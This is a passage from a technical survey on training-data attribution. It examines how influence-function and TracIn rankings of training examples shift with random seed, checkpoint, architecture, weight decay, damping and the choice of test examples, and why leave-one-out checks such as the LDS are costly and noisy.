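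When two training examples have the same mean influence, the better one to remove can depend on how many models the developer will train. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two harmful examples with equal mean effects. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% with probability 0.1 and otherwise has no effect. A developer who will retrain only once has more reason to remove the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best has more reason to remove the second.

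Panda and colleagues propose measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell whether it was in the training set. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this measure approaches a form described by a single number, so all examples can again be ranked. This settles the ranking only for people who accept this definition of influence.

### Influence functions as a limit of training

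The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the same formula can also be derived from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of one example through every step of training. This connection is easiest to see with gradient descent on the whole training set.

1. Reduce the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step becomes $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,[\nabla R(\theta_t)-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)]$.

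2. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. Differentiating the training step gives

$$r_{t+1}=(\mathbf{1}-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of the current one.

3. If training settles at a minimum $\hat\theta$ with an invertible Hessian, $r_t$ stops changing. Then $Hr=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, so $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the test gradient gives the influence score.

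With random batches, the recursion uses the Hessian of the current batch, and the second term appears only when $z$ is in that batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the limit still holds for runs that end at a local minimum, provided the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and several technical conditions hold. If the Hessian has completely flat directions, a pseudoinverse that leaves them out replaces the inverse. The limit then has an extra part along those directions, and this part can depend on the history of the run. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the extra part hardly affected the outputs.

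Influence functions don't require a convex loss or a unique minimum. A score computed at the end of a long run estimates how that run would have ended if the example had been given slightly less weight. Repeating the calculation over many seeds approximates $Y$ without retraining the model for every example.

The theorem applies to each run at that run's own minimum, so two runs that reach different minima can still have different gradients, Hessians and rankings. It also assumes that training continues long enough, while engineers usually stop early. The limit contains no damping, so it doesn't help an analyst choose λ.

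### How much scores vary between runs

K and Søgaard made the clearest direct measurement, though it is old and used small networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. They changed one source of variation at a time, trained four models for each and compared the influence scores for every pair of models. The table gives the average rank correlation and the average overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings.

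| What differs between runs | Influence functions: rank correlation | Influence functions: shared top tenth | TracIn: rank correlation | TracIn: shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.01 | 26% | 0.83 | 56% |
| Data order | 0.07 | 33% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Batch size | 0.01 | 30% | 0.94 | 75% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of the examples in their top tenths, so influence-function rankings agreed slightly more on the top examples than the correlations suggest. TracIn's rankings were much more stable, but changing the initial weights still replaced almost half of the top tenth. If a data owner is paid only for examples in that group, their payment could depend heavily on the seed.

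The inverse Hessian probably caused much of the instability of influence functions. Without it, the dot product of the two gradients had a rank correlation of 0.66 across initial weights in the same kind of network. Heavy damping brings the scores closer to this dot product, so it might also make them more stable, but K and Søgaard did not report testing this.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked whether scores stand out from the variation between runs. They used 150 training and 900 test images from three digit classes, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. For each source of randomness, they trained ten models and took the last five checkpoints of each, which gave 50 samples of the score for every pair of training and test images. They then tested whether each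 pair's score differed from zero. A p-value close to zero is strong evidence that it does, while pure noise would give p-values that average 0.5 in an ideal test.

When the initial weights varied, the average p-value for influence functions was 0.35 on the digits and 0.58 on the photographs, and retraining was about as noisy. When the initial weights were fixed and only the batches varied, the average p-value fell below 0.001 on the digits but only to 0.48 on the photographs. Fixing the initial weights also helped less in larger networks. On the digits, with only the batches varying, the average p-value was 0.46 for a three-layer convolutional network and 0.37 for a vision transformer, a larger image model.

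These p-values are a rough guide, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other and aren't independent samples. The tests also check only whether scores differ from zero, so they can miss two examples with clearly positive scores swapping ranks between runs. This may partly explain why data order mattered so little for digits in this study and so much in K and Søgaard's, though the two studies also used different implementations and datasets.

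Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with little noise in most of their experiments, especially with small datasets and fixed initial weights. The pairs with the steadiest influence scores also tended to be the steadiest under retraining. Changing the seed therefore gives an analyst much more control over the scores of some examples than others.

More recent work confirms that data order matters but provides less evidence about ranks. Panda and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the first two examples of one class between runs. The example that originally came first scored high in that position and much lower when it came later. The team found low consistency across shuffles for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn.

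They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds on a set of instructions and answers that included 50 added biased examples about either Joe Biden or abortion. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. On average, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE, their own method, than for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, so the choice of method affects how much the seed matters. But the ratio becomes very large when the mean is near zero, and the 64% figure doesn't show how many examples changed rank. All three runs also started from the same pretrained model, so the test leaves out the randomness of pretraining.

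Evidence is thinnest for pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with one fixed seed for each training-set size, so their results can't show how much the rankings depend on the seed. None of these studies reports how well influence rankings agree between language models pretrained with different seeds. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that larger networks are noisier, but their largest model had about 600,000 trainable parameters, so extending the trend to models with billions is a guess.

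### Why the checkpoint matters

Scores can also change within a single run. As a network learns to fit an example, the example's gradient usually shrinks, and the Hessian changes. An example can even switch from helpful to harmful, because its effect depends on what the network has already learnt.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how a training example's influence changes during training. They used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog improves the network's predictions for the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes those predictions worse. Retraining without the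 dog and tracking the loss over time gave a similar pattern. In another experiment, they removed an example only during short stretches of training, and the effect was largest when the stretch coincided with the peak of the example's influence.

They explain these changes with a variant of the influence function that replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters near the checkpoint. An example counts as helpful if its loss and the test loss tend to rise and fall together over this distribution, so that their covariance is positive. Suppose the distribution is moving from one kind of solution, $U$, to another, $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance is then

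$$C=C_{\text{within}}+\pi_U\pi_V\,\Delta_z\,\Delta_{\text{test}},$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance inside each kind of solution, and $\Delta_z$ and $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ are the differences in expected loss between the two kinds. The second term is largest when both are equally likely.

Suppose $C_{\text{within}}$ is 0.2, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on $z$ by 2 but raises the test loss by 1. When $\pi_U$ is 0.95, the covariance is about 0.1 and $z$ looks helpful. Halfway through the transition, the covariance is −0.3 and $z$ looks harmful. Once $V$ has taken over, the covariance returns to 0.2. The sign can therefore depend on whether a checkpoint falls in the middle of a transition.

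Lee and colleagues also report similar sudden changes in language models around known stages of training, for tokens with structural roles such as delimiters. They used their own variant of the influence function, but a damped version of the classical one behaved similarly in the small network.

The last checkpoint is the natural choice for explaining a finished model. An earlier one can also be defensible, because Wang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best LDS varies by task.

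### Methods that follow the trajectory

TracIn adds up gradient products from several checkpoints, so if a training example helps early and hurts later, the total includes both effects. The analyst still has to decide which checkpoints to include. Suppose example A contributes 4, 1 and −2 at three checkpoints, and example B contributes 0, 1 and 1. A ranks above B with all three checkpoints (3 to 2), but below B without the first (−1 to 2). The analyst could justify leaving out the first checkpoint on the grounds that the network had barely learnt anything by then, or including it on the grounds that the loss was falling fastest.

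Using every training step would remove this choice but make the scores depend more on the order of the data. The idealised version of TracIn processes one example at a time and credits it with the whole change in test loss at that step. In K and Søgaard's experiment with digits, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.43 between data orders, compared with 0.95 for the checkpoint version. An example that comes early, when there is still much to learn, gets credit that would have gone to a similar example if that one had come first.

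Analysts also have to choose how to combine the checkpoints. LESS averages the similarity between training and test gradients, while f-INE compares whole distributions of similarities. In an example from Panda and colleagues, f-INE ranked a planted story about Biden's childhood with a subtle negative slant in the top 10% of training examples. LESS did not rank it among the most influential, because the average similarity was unremarkable and the signal came from a few unusually high values. f-INE found more of the planted examples when it used more checkpoints. The main experiments used 100 as a compromise, because time and memory were limited.

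Unrolled differentiation follows training more faithfully than TracIn because the recursion for $r_t$ also tracks how later steps amplify or reduce an earlier effect. In the form given above, however, each training example needs its own recursion through the entire run. SOURCE, which Bae and co-authors introduced in 2024, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature within each as roughly stable. The analyst must choose the segments and the checkpoints that represent them. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE out of their comparison because it is hard to scale to many test examples.

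Both methods still measure influence within a single training run. Even an exact derivative through every training step depends on that run's initial weights and batches, so a different seed can change how training examples rank by influence.

### What averaging over runs removes

Averaging the scores from $k$ independent runs divides their variance by $k$. Suppose the difference between A's score and B's is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 in A's favor and a standard deviation of 4. A single run then ranks B above A about 40% of the time. Averaging 20 runs reduces this to about 13%, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to less than 1%.

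The number of runs needed depends on the method. K and Søgaard averaged scores over 20 models with different initial weights and data orders, then repeated this with 20 other models. For TracIn on the digits, the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores rose from 0.81 for single models to 0.94 for the averages, and the overlap between their top tenths rose from 62% to 82%. Averaging did not help influence functions. Their correlation was 0.008 for single models and 0.005 for the averages, and the overlap stayed at 29%.

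Averaging might still work for influence functions if it used enough runs. If each run adds independent noise of the same size, two averages, each over $k$ runs, should correlate at $k\rho_1/(1+(k-1)\rho_1)$, where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between single runs. With $\rho_1 = 0.008$, averaging 20 runs would give a correlation of only 0.14, and reaching 0.8 would take about 500 runs. A steadier solver or more damping might therefore help more than another 20 models.

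Averaging over seeds can't remove differences that come from choices shared by every run. Averages over the same 100 models may be very stable at both epoch 5 and epoch 50, but the two rankings can still differ. The same holds for λ, the choice of checkpoints in TracIn, and the choice between mean and Wasserstein influence. With enough runs, $x_{30}$ would reliably come first by one of these two measures and $x_{31}$ by the other.

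Averaging also changes what a score measures. The average describes an example's typical effect under a training recipe, but a company usually releases one model, trained with one seed. A writer whose book had an unusually large effect on that model could argue that only that model's scores matter. The company could reply that the effect was an accident of the seed and that payment should follow the average. Training more models would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about whether payment should depend on the released model or the recipe.

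## Architecture, weight decay and the choice of test example

An analyst can change the training recipe as well as the seed, for example by using a deeper network or adjusting weight decay, a penalty on large parameters meant to limit overfitting. Most research on these choices concerns how accurately influence scores predict the results of retraining. Fewer studies have looked at whether two architectures rank the same data differently.

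### Accuracy in larger networks

The debate about accuracy goes back to a 2020 study by Basu and colleagues, who compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining in networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because it needs only a small network, for which the exact Hessian can be computed. They trained each network for 60,000 steps and picked the test flower with the highest loss. From the sixth of the training flowers with the highest influence scores, they removed one at a time, each time continuing from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps.

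For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in a network with eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues think this sharper curvature makes the formula's linear approximation less accurate.

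The weight-decay comparison changes two things at once, because the Hessian was singular without weight decay and the team had to add damping of 0.001. Weight decay itself acts partly like damping, since a penalty of $c\|\theta\|^2$ in the training loss adds $2c$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian at a given point. Unlike damping, it also moves the point where training ends, which changes the gradients.

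The team then tested networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence on it. LeNet is an early convolutional network with 44,000 parameters, and VGG and ResNet are families of much deeper networks, numbered by how many layers they have. The table gives the rank correlations between the influence estimates and the results of retraining.

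| Architecture | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, influence estimates become much less accurate as networks get deeper, and weight decay improves them in every network. The CIFAR-10 results fit Basu and colleagues' summary less well, because estimates for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 were all more accurate without weight decay. They suggest that different architectures may need different amounts of it. In the small CNN, accuracy began to fall once the weight-decay factor passed 0.01, while in one deeper network it rose from 0.47 to 0.72 as the factor increased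 from 0.03 to 0.075.

Each figure in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little. If we treat the 40 images as a random sample, VGG13's gain from dropping weight decay is less than one standard error and ResNet18's is just under two. The gap between the small CNN and ResNet50 on MNIST is more than four standard errors. The decline with size is therefore much better supported than the reversal on CIFAR-10, though these calculations don't account for how the results might change with a different test image.

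The largest test used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test images, the team removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more epochs without it. The resulting changes in test loss had a correlation below 0.15 with the influence scores for both test images. But two more epochs on the full dataset also changed the loss, lowering it by 0.679 on one test image and raising it by 0.066 on the other. Changes like these can be larger than the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations may reflect noise in the retraining as well as errors in the scores.

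### How much of this came from the evaluation

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the evaluation may have caused much of the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to its lack of statistical testing.

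Their own design may also have hidden an effect of depth. They computed influence for the last layer only, and retrained only that layer. In the depth experiment every hidden layer had five units, so adding layers did not change the size of the last layer or the number of parameters in the influence calculation.

Epifano and colleagues also object to retraining from the trained parameters. After they removed an example, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST. This suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum, whereas the influence-function formula assumes that it stays there. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut and found that retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations. Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody had shown this for large datasets.

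Another complaint is that rank correlation ignores the sizes of the errors. In one of their examples, two networks both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted changes in loss followed the true ones closely only in the first. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a loss, but it matters less when the ranking decides who gets paid, because payment then depends on the order.

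For larger networks, Epifano and colleagues got much the same result as the study they criticise. They ran each experiment ten times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, not for LeNet or VGG13. One reason may be that single examples matter less in large datasets. Removing one flower from Iris takes away about 1/150 of the total weight, while removing one MNIST digit takes away 1/60,000. Epifano and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that the scores are inaccurate, but a faulty test can't show that they are accurate either.

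Hong and colleagues avoided the disputed shortcut, because the LDS uses models trained from scratch. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to four and then eight lowered the LDS for every curvature matrix they tried, including the exact Hessian, but varying the width from 32 to 128 made little difference. These results support Basu and colleagues on depth and Epifano and colleagues on width. However, the networks were tiny and all trained for 100 epochs, so the deeper ones may also have been further from convergence.

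The evidence on accuracy in language models is also discouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models on 64,000 instruction-response examples. They used EK-FAC to score how much each example encouraged the model to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They then deleted the 1,600 highest- or lowest-scoring examples, or doubled their weight, and trained again. The effects were weak, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably exceed those of treating 1,600 random examples the same way. This is a demanding test, because deleting 2.5% of the data is a much larger change than the formula describes. The ranking did carry some information, since rewriting the responses in the selected examples changed the models' behaviour far more than rewriting random ones.

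### Agreement between architectures

Poor agreement with retraining doesn't show that two architectures rank the data differently, since both could be wrong in the same way. Accurate rankings can also differ, because removing an example may affect one network more than another.

The results of Basu and colleagues can't settle this, even though they cover six architectures. They compared each network's scores with that network's own retraining, on a test image chosen by that network's loss. Even a shared test image and a shared set of retraining results would leave a lot open. If two rankings correlate with the same third ranking at $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

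$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

For correlations of 0.87 and 0.22, this range runs from −0.29 to 0.67.

In the most direct comparison, Luo and colleagues ranked examples separately with each of their four models and counted how many of the 1,600 top and bottom examples the models shared. Two unrelated rankings would share about 2.5%. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, which belong to the same family, shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones. This overlap is far above chance, but more than half of the top examples changed with model size.

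Gemma3-4B differed more sharply. Its bottom 1,600 included 15.2% of the top 1,600 for OLMo2-1B, 14.0% of those for OLMo2-7B and 12.5% of those for Qwen3.5-2B. So about 240 examples that ranked among the most helpful for OLMo2-1B ranked among the most harmful for Gemma3-4B. If payment followed these rankings, the owners of those examples would have a large financial stake in which model the analyst used.

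These models differ in pretraining data as well as architecture, and some were fine-tuned with different learning rates. Luo and colleagues don't report how much the ranking changes when the same model is fine-tuned with different seeds, so some of the disagreement could be noise between runs.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, report more reassuring results. They computed TRAK scores with ResNets of many widths and used the LDS to measure how well each set of scores predicted the largest network's outputs. On ImageNet, the largest network's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

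Scores from a small network can therefore be nearly as useful as scores from the large one, but similar LDS values don't imply similar rankings. With correlations as low as 0.21 and 0.19, the two sets of predictions for a test image could have any correlation from −0.92 to 1.00 under the formula above. Khaddaj and colleagues show top-ranked training images that largely overlap between network sizes, but they don't report a number for the overlap. They vary only the width of one kind of network.

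They also compared language models, changing the whole training set rather than single examples. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Datasets that gave low losses in the small models generally did so in the large ones too, although the small models used 175 times less computing power. The agreement was weaker for models with 40 million parameters on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. An analyst can cite this work to justify using a small model as a stand-in, so that trying several architectures takes less computing power.

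Some of the disagreement between rankings may come from the influence formula rather than the networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured influence by retraining alone. They trained networks on 2,000 random subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and estimated how much including each training image raised the chance of classifying each test image correctly. The pairs of images with the strongest effects were very similar for ResNet50, ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet, and the remaining differences mostly followed differences in the networks' accuracy. The strongest true effects therefore seem to be largely shared among image classifiers of similar accuracy. An analyst who gets very different top examples from two such networks should suspect noise in the scores before concluding that the networks learnt from different images.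 However, the comparison covers only the strongest pairs and averages over far more models than an influence-function study would use.

The choice of layers made a much bigger difference. When Feldman and Zhang fixed the earlier layers of a ResNet50 and retrained only the last one, the influential pairs changed greatly, and the two images in most of the new pairs didn't look alike. The fixed layers had already learnt from every training image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed only part of its effect. Epifano and colleagues also used last-layer scores, which are a common shortcut.

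A study can separate the effect of architecture from noise by training each architecture many times and checking whether rankings differ more between architectures than between runs of the same one. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) does this for difficulty scores, which measure how hard an example is to learn. For most of these scores, eight well-chosen examples were enough to tell perfectly whether a network was a VGG-16 or a ResNet-20. Architecture therefore clearly affects the scores of some examples and hardly affects others. Influence scores may behave in the same way, but none of the studies discussed here has tested this.

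Least is known about pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues used a small GPT-2 for up to 1.3 billion training tokens and a medium one for larger amounts, so model size and the amount of data changed together. Nobody in this literature has reported how well influence rankings agree between language models with different architectures pretrained on the same text. There is no comparable figure for weight decay either, since Basu and colleagues measured only its effect on accuracy.

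### Choosing the test examples

An analyst has to train another network to change the architecture or the weight decay, but not to change the test example. For each new test example, the analyst solves once for the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. The score for a test set is the average of the scores for its members, so an analyst who has these scores can get the ranking for any subset with only some addition.

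Suppose training image A scores 5, 0 and 1 on three test images, and B scores 1, 2 and 2. A has the higher average, 2 to 1.67. If the analyst drops the first test image, B has the higher average, 2 to 0.5. Feldman and Zhang found that the very strongest influences in their data almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. If the first test image is a near-duplicate of A, one analyst might reasonably exclude it because it makes the test too easy, and another might keep it because users will also submit familiar images.

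Influence rankings should differ somewhat between test examples, because a photograph that helps a network recognise aeroplanes may not help it recognise birds. This becomes a problem when a question doesn't specify a test set, as with "Which data contributed most to this model?", because the analyst then has to choose one.

A narrower question can still leave a choice of test examples. Luo and colleagues ranked training examples using 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. Rewriting the selected examples strongly affected how models handled both kinds of question, but it didn't consistently beat rewriting random examples for questions that leave out necessary context. Someone asked to rank the data behind a model's tendency to decline could reasonably include or leave out this third kind, and that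 choice might change the ranking.

The accuracy of influence estimates is only a limited guide to which test examples to use. For the small CNN on MNIST, Basu and colleagues found rank correlations between the estimates and retraining that ranged from 0.92 to 0.38, depending on the test image. Switching from the test image with the highest loss to one with a median loss lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29 for LeNet on MNIST, and from 0.36 to 0.09 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. But the same switch raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.35 for ResNet18 on MNIST. An analyst could defend choosing high-loss images because their scores are often more accurate, or typical images because they represent ordinary use.

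Researchers also choose how to combine the test examples. In a plain average, high-loss examples often count for more because their gradients are larger. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length so that outliers don't dominate the scores, which gives the test examples more equal weight.

There are limits to what picking test examples can achieve. If B scores higher than A on every available test example, no average of those scores will put A first. *RelatIF* (2020) gives an idea of how tight these limits are. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, only 4,869 of the 50,000 training images ranked in the top five for any of 10,000 test images.

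RelatIF, the scoring method the paper proposes, can loosen this limit. It ranks training images higher if they matter for the test image without having a large effect on the rest of the model. With it, the pool grew to about 26,400 images. An owner whose image never reaches a top five under the standard score might therefore find a test image that puts it there under RelatIF. These counts use one test image at a time, so they don't show how many training images could reach the top five for a whole test set that an analyst could justify using.

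## Why no cheap test shows which ranking is right

Selective reporting means computing rankings under several defensible settings and publishing only the convenient one. If other people could easily check a published ranking against a correct answer, they would often notice a setting chosen for its result. But researchers disagree about what the scores should match, and the most widely used check takes hundreds of training runs. Even a setting that does well on that check can misrank the one training example in dispute.

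### What damped influence functions estimate

Leave-one-out retraining seems to give the correct answer, but damped influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead, as Bae and colleagues showed. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at the end of ordinary training, whether or not training has converged. Three changes turn leave-one-out retraining into the PBRF:

1. Retraining starts from $\theta^s$ (the warm-start gap).
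2. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$ (the proximity gap).
3. A new objective, which $\theta^s$ already minimises, replaces the training loss (the non-convergence gap).

Only the linearisation error and the solver error then separate the PBRF from the influence formula. When example $z$ is removed, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

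$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the prediction at $\theta^s$. It equals the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old prediction. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels.

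The one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2 and 6 shows why the third change matters. Suppose training stopped early, at 4 instead of the mean, 3. Without the value 1, the best fit is the mean of 2 and 6, which is also 4, so continuing to train without the 1 leaves the parameter where it is. The 1 appears to have no influence only because finishing the training lowers the parameter by 1 and removing the 1 raises it by 1.

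The PBRF leaves out the unfinished training. Without damping, it moves the parameter to 5.5, while the influence formula predicts 5.0. With λ = 1, the PBRF moves the parameter to 4.6 and the formula predicts 4.5, so the formula comes closer to its target when λ is larger.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in a multilayer perceptron, where more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. An analyst could therefore raise the damping λ until the scores matched the PBRF almost perfectly, while the PBRF moved further from the result of retraining.

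They also compared influence estimates with three possible targets on a tenth of MNIST, using λ = 0.001. For each network, they removed 20 random training examples one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change under each target.

| Network | Retraining from the original initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
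|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.45 to differ clearly from zero. None of the correlations in the first column are that large, but all of those with the PBRF are. In a small language model, the largest part of the gap came from unfinished training. The formula also becomes less accurate when many examples are removed at once, so it is a weaker guide for someone who owns thousands of documents.

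Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as a new gold standard because computing it is easier than retraining and it can still identify influential or mislabelled examples. Grosse and colleagues adopted it for large language models, Barez and colleagues call it a classical approach, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as the exact influence for a different object.

The PBRF can show that a solver has not converged, but it can't show which of two settings is right. Its definition includes both λ and $\theta^s$, and $\theta^s$ depends on the architecture, the seed and the checkpoint. Two analysts can therefore publish contradictory rankings, each matching its own PBRF perfectly. Someone who wants to know what the model would be like without a particular book still has good reason to insist on leave-one-out retraining.

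### The cost and noise of retraining

If everyone agrees that good scores are those that predict the results of retraining, the usual check is the LDS. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) recommends it as a practical alternative to thousands of leave-one-out runs, but Wang and colleagues note that checks of this kind typically take hundreds or thousands of training runs. They designed their rule for λ to need no retraining for this reason.

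The LDS also depends on how the evaluator sets it up. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, every method scored higher when the evaluation covered a smaller set of training examples. An LDS of 0.4 in one study may therefore reflect better or worse attribution scores than the same LDS in another.

Randomness in retraining lowers the measured LDS further. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. A retrained model's output on a test example depends on which subset of the data it was trained on and on the seed. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance due to the choice of subset and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance due to the seed. The noise-to-signal ratio is

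$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

If an evaluator trains $R$ models on each subset and averages their outputs, the seed still contributes a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged and only makes the outputs more variable. A true correlation of $\rho$ then appears as

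$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/R}}.$$

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated κ for three combinations of dataset and network, taking the median over test examples. QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, and BERT is an older language model.

| Dataset and network | κ | Share of the true correlation left with one model per subset | With five models per subset |
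|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

For CIFAR-10 with one model per subset, the denominator is $\sqrt{4.43}$, or about 2.10, so the measured correlation is 48% of the true one. With five models per subset, the denominator is $\sqrt{1.686}$, or about 1.30, and the measured correlation is 77% of the true one. A method with a true correlation of 0.50 would therefore have a measured correlation of 0.24 with one model and 0.39 with five. With 20 models per subset, the measured correlation would still be 8% below the true one.

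The two language models probably have lower ratios because every run started from the same pretrained network. The seed changed only the order of the data and other details of fine-tuning. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence about how noisy an evaluation would be if it also repeated pretraining.

κ describes the outputs of retrained models, not the attribution scores. A κ of 3.43 doesn't mean that influence rankings are mostly noise, or that another seed would reorder them. Vary and colleagues treat noise in the scores separately, with its own ratio $c$.

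For any one test example, noise in retraining shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one setting over another, but it makes them harder to tell apart. If two settings have true correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 on CIFAR-10, training one model per subset lowers the measured correlations to 0.24 and 0.19. With 100 subsets, the standard error of a single test example's correlation is about 0.1, so the worse setting could easily score higher. Averaging over many test examples helps only if the dispute is about which setting is better on average.

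### How much cheaper the check has become

Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. An evaluator trains at least two models on each subset, uses the differences between them to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, subtracts this from the observed variance and recalculates the correlation. Simply averaging the results from more models per subset also reduces the noise, but it leaves fewer subsets for the same number of runs. According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with averaging alone and four times as many with the correction.

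In their tests, two models per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-model LDS as accurately as plain averaging, with a fifth to half as many training runs. At that rate, the 500 runs Park and colleagues used for one evaluation would fall to 100–250.

A second correction removes a bias that comes from computing a rank correlation on a limited number of subsets. On CIFAR-10, the corrected LDS was as accurate with 32 subsets as the uncorrected LDS was with 96. That test averaged over 2,000 test images and used 40 models per subset, so 32 subsets still required training 1,280 models. However, the gains were similar with five models per subset.

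Selective reporting is riskier, at least for small networks, because the outputs of the retrained models don't depend on λ, the curvature matrix or the projection. An evaluator can retrain once and then test any number of these choices. Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of 12,000 retrained models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the two text datasets. Anyone who doubts a ranking for one of these networks can check, without training anything, how well the ranking's settings predict those outputs.

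Changing the architecture, weight decay or length of training requires a new set of retrained models. Almost no one could afford even 100 pretraining runs of a large language model, each on half the data.

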